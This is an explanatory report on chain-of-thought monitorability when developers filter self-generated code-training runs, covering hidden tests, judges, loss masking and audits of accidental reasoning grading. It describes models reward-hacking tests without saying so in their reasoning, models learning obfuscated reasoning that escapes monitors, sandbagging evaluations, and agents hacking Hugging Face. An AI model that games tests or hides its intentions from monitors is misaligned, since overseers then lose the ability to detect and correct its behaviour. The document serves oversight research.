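OpenAI uses the word "tax" for both the extra computing and a loss of capability. Capability is lost because the developer could have got slightly better results by using the same extra computing to let the larger model think for longer. OpenAI describes this loss as small in its summary but gives no percentage, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a large model solves 60% of a set of tasks with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a model a quarter of its size needs 8,000 tokens to do as well. Computing per token is roughly proportional to size, so the smaller model uses about twice as much computing in total. If the large model could solve 63% with 2,000 tokens, which also doubles its computing, the tax is three percentage points of capability. Users might also wait longer for the smaller model, which OpenAI left out of its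 comparison.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably more or less monitorable than expected from the trend. It also measured capability on the same kinds of tasks it had used in training, so the tradeoff could be different on unfamiliar tasks.

A developer can leave the reasoning unselected and still deploy the largest model with the shortest reasoning, but this combination may be wasteful. The developer would be accepting worse training data to protect the reasoning, even though the model writes little of it for a monitor to read.

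*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compares capability and monitorability across training checkpoints of small models and reports a weak and variable relationship. For Qwen3-4B, monitorability tended to rise with performance on code and fall with performance on mathematics. Training on instruction-following data made a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. Developers of code models might therefore lose little capability by keeping their models monitorable, although one four-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for that.

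Developers could also limit the extra compute by asking a model follow-up questions only on runs that need a closer look. OpenAI tried asking such questions after a model had finished, for example whether it had done something sketchy, with its earlier reasoning still in its context. This generally helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning was short. The reasoning the model wrote before its follow-up answer helped more than the answer alone. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

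The repair method that Anwar and colleagues developed also eases the tradeoff between monitorability and shorter reasoning. The share of lost monitorability that repaired models regained was generally larger than the share of the savings from shorter reasoning that they gave up. This was true even on a stricter score that counted only the worst of four chains of thought for each question. The stricter score is useful because an overseer may need the run whose reasoning is least informative.

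Monitoring requires compute on top of the monitorability tax. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors. Besides reading the reasoning, that system checks activations at every token and sends possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions. But a developer who accepts the monitorability tax gets very little in return if the reasoning isn't monitored.

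### Better checks on the code

Hidden tests can do much of what people want from a reasoning filter, but someone has to write them and make sure the model can't see or edit them. They can catch a hack whether or not the model mentions the hack in its reasoning, and in the invented example from earlier they left far fewer hacks than the filter did. Wang and colleagues' results also support closing loopholes over filtering.

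Even perfect tests would keep an honest program that the model wrote after planning to cheat. Tests can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning if developers add them only for tricks they have noticed. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed reward hacking might push a model toward misbehavior that is more likely to go undetected.

A judge that sees only the code can catch some things that tests miss, such as a table of expected outputs that happens to cover the hidden cases too. The judge must be able to tell special-casing from ordinary handling of unusual inputs. The pipeline must also withhold the reasoning from the judge, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally failed to do. Even then, training on the judge's choices may favor less candid reasoning, as happened in reinforcement learning experiments with output penalties.

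Before the judge reads the code, a developer could delete the comments and replace the variable names with neutral ones. This would hide some of the wording that tends to accompany candid reasoning, without changing the program's logic. This seems untested for self-training, and it could make legitimate code harder to judge.

### Using the monitor to judge tasks

A monitor that reads the reasoning can still help build a training set if the developer uses its verdicts to judge the tasks. When it flags a run, the developer can drop every run on that task, or find and fix the flaw in the task's tests and recheck all the runs, including the unflagged ones. In both cases, the developer no longer chooses between runs on the same task based on their reasoning.

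In an invented example, a model has ten passing runs on each of 100 tasks. On 80 tasks, every run is honest. On another ten, each task has three honest runs, six verbalized hacks and one silent hack. On the last ten, each task has six honest runs and four silent hacks. The monitor flags every verbalized hack and nothing else.

| What the developer does with the flags | Honest runs kept | Verbalized hacks kept | Silent hacks kept |
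|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 890 | 60 | 50 |
| Drops the flagged runs | 890 | 0 | 50 |
| Drops every task with a flagged run | 860 | 0 | 40 |
| Repairs the tests for those tasks and rechecks their runs | 890 | 0 | 40 |
| Repairs a flaw shared by all 20 tasks and rechecks their runs | 890 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping whole tasks removes ten silent hacks that the monitor missed, but it also loses 30 honest runs. Those runs probably come from harder tasks, where cheating is more tempting and honest solutions are especially useful for training. Repairing the tests keeps the honest runs, but someone has to understand each flaw well enough to fix it.

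The benefit is largest when many tasks share a flaw, as with the two widespread hacks that Baker and colleagues found. Their repairs are the best evidence for using a monitor this way, though those repairs took place during reinforcement learning. No one seems to have tested dropping whole tasks from a self-training set.

Both methods can still leave a pool in which none of the hacks appear in the chain of thought, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. The monitor never flags the tasks with these hacks. A developer can find some of them by running hidden tests and checking the model's actions on a random sample of tasks as well as on the flagged ones.

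### Training on the code but not the reasoning

A developer can keep the reasoning in each training example as context but mask it from the loss. Fine-tuning then trains the model to write the code given the reasoning, but not to write the reasoning.

In principle, this lets a developer choose runs with a reasoning-quality filter without directly training the model to write suspicious plans or the kind of reasoning the filter approves. But the model would get much less instruction in how to work through a problem, and that kind of instruction helped the small models in *CoT-Proxy*.

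Masking doesn't completely isolate the reasoning, because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the code. What the model learns also depends on how the two relate. If the reasoning plans a trick and the code carries it out, training makes the model more likely to act on such plans. If the reasoning plans a trick but the code contains no hack, as in some of the perfect-labels runs, training teaches the model to depart from its stated plan. That may improve its behavior, but it makes the reasoning a worse guide to what the model will do.

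Twist and colleagues' experiment with missing reasoning suggests that a mask can help a model keep reasoning, but it doesn't show what happens when the reasoning is present and suspicious. Applying the mask to the 146 perfect-labels runs would help answer that. It would also come close to the test several commenters wanted, in which a model trains on the honest code alone.

### A separate summary for users

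OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarize or sanitize the raw reasoning before users see it. Overseers can still read the original, so the developer has less reason to train the main model to write presentable reasoning. This approach requires running another model and controlling access to the original reasoning, and it doesn't improve the training data.

The summaries can still create pressure on the reasoning if the developer uses them in training. If users rate answers after reading the summaries, for example, their opinions of the reasoning can affect later training of the main model. Training a successor on the summaries instead of the original reasoning is also fine-tuning on rewritten text, which made a model less monitorable in Yong and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI suggests the summarizer but reports no test of whether it protects the main model's reasoning.

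### A deliberate choice or a default

A developer may keep every passing run only because a test gate is easy to build. The resulting training set could be identical to that of a developer who wants to protect the chain of thought, but nothing would stop a colleague from adding a readability judge in the next round. A developer who deliberately leaves the reasoning unselected would need a written policy that covers fine-tuning data as well as reinforcement learning, technical checks that enforce the policy, and measurements of monitorability before and after training.

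OpenAI has published the most on this. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that the company aims to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains of thought. The words "strong" and "directly" leave considerable room for interpretation. For example, a single round of filtering might not count as strong pressure.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also say that automated graders should not be able to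 see a model's reasoning. This recommendation does not show that no grader can see it. The guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalize models that exploit their environments, so training pressure on outputs could still affect the reasoning.

Fine-tuning data is the largest gap in this policy. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They do recommend AI agents and manual review to clean training datasets, but the article doesn't say whether a reviewer may reject an example because of its reasoning. If reviewers may, the cleanup could work as a reasoning-quality filter.

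OpenAI has also intentionally supervised reasoning through fine-tuning. *Deliberative alignment* describes its method for teaching models to follow safety rules. The training examples include reasoning that contains the rules and works out how to apply them, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on both this reasoning and the rest of the output. This favors some reasoning because of its content, though it doesn't necessarily make a model conceal anything. Anyone writing a policy that covers fine-tuning would have to decide whether to permit this and how to check its effects. In these statements, OpenAI doesn't say whether it selects successful code runs on the quality of their reasoning.

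Anthropic's practice is harder to assess. In its account of the company's accidents, Redwood Research mentions no Anthropic rule about filtering fine-tuning data. Redwood thinks it plausible that the examples used before reinforcement learning include some in which a model clearly did some reasoning that it didn't write down, and that this habit spread to other tasks. The Google DeepMind researchers who worked on the paper by Korbak and colleagues wrote as individuals, so their recommendations don't commit the company. This evidence doesn't show whether either company filters fine-tuning data on its reasoning.

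### Checking that a policy works

A written rule doesn't help much if one team's grader breaks it unnoticed. Redwood Research explains that OpenAI discovered its accidental grading after it built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and scanned earlier runs with it. The review discusses the system only in connection with reinforcement learning. A developer would need a similar check for the scripts that select fine-tuning data.

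Such checks can take little time. Redwood Research speculates that noticing the problem in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contained reasoning, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. An auditor would need to read about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance, so an automated check is much more practical.

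Guan and colleagues committed OpenAI to reporting monitorability in the system cards for its future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. They added results to the cards for several earlier models. They also released most of their test datasets, so a smaller developer can test a model before and after self-training, including on some programming tasks that can't be completed honestly. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

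The comparison can easily go wrong if the model's behavior changes at the same time. Some of the tests sample a model 30 times on a question with a hint, or some other addition, and 30 times without it. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of target answers with and without the addition, its estimated effect is

*p*₁ − *p*₀

OpenAI's original method kept every question where the addition's estimated effect was positive. But when an addition has no effect, about half of the estimates will be positive by chance, and the monitor is marked down for missing an influence that didn't exist. On a test of whether models underperform on purpose, this made monitorability appear to drop late in a reinforcement-learning run, when the addition had almost no effect on most questions.

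The revised method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a question counts and the rest to score it. To count, a question must have an estimated effect more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance. With 18 samples in each condition, an increase from 4 target answers to 10 would qualify, but an increase from 4 to 9 would not. After about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, so the developers would no longer report a score for that test.

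A developer who tests a reasoning filter could run into the same problem. If the filter makes the model hack less, a monitor will have fewer hacks to find, and the estimate of monitorability will be less certain. The developer may need many more test runs after filtering than before, or tests where the monitor looks for a harmless property that is still common.

### Developers who don't rely on the chain of thought

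A developer who doesn't use the chain of thought for oversight may lose little by selecting on it, and could reasonably prefer better training data and rely on hidden tests, isolation and monitoring of the model's actions. The case is especially strong for a small code model whose reasoning nobody plans to read. Redwood Research says that the claims in Anthropic's risk report don't currently rely much on CoT monitorability, which was therefore not a top priority for the company, so Redwood Research doesn't treat the accidental exposures as representative of Anthropic's safety work in general.

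But later overseers may need the reasoning that current ones don't use. Redwood Research warns that if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training future models, those models could partially inherit its obfuscated thinking. A later team might then rely on reasoning that earlier filtering had made less informative, without knowing how much was missing.

A developer's own needs can also change quickly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring to more of its models' activity with tools after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The automated investigators in that system examine any available reasoning. A company that had spent years selecting reasoning for its appearance might get less help from such investigators when it suddenly needed them.

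A model's reasoning can also provide evidence about its goals, even if other safeguards would stop it from doing harm. If the model stops mentioning power-seeking goals, as in Redwood Research's example of weak pressure, researchers trying to understand it lose an early warning, though a developer who only wants to block harmful actions might see no loss.

Some of this damage may be reversible, although Anwar and colleagues' repair only partly restored monitoring in their coding experiment. A developer who wants to filter can also save the unfiltered runs and the model from before the filtering, so that a later team could start again from those. But that team couldn't recall a model the developer had already released or undo the training of other models on its outputs.
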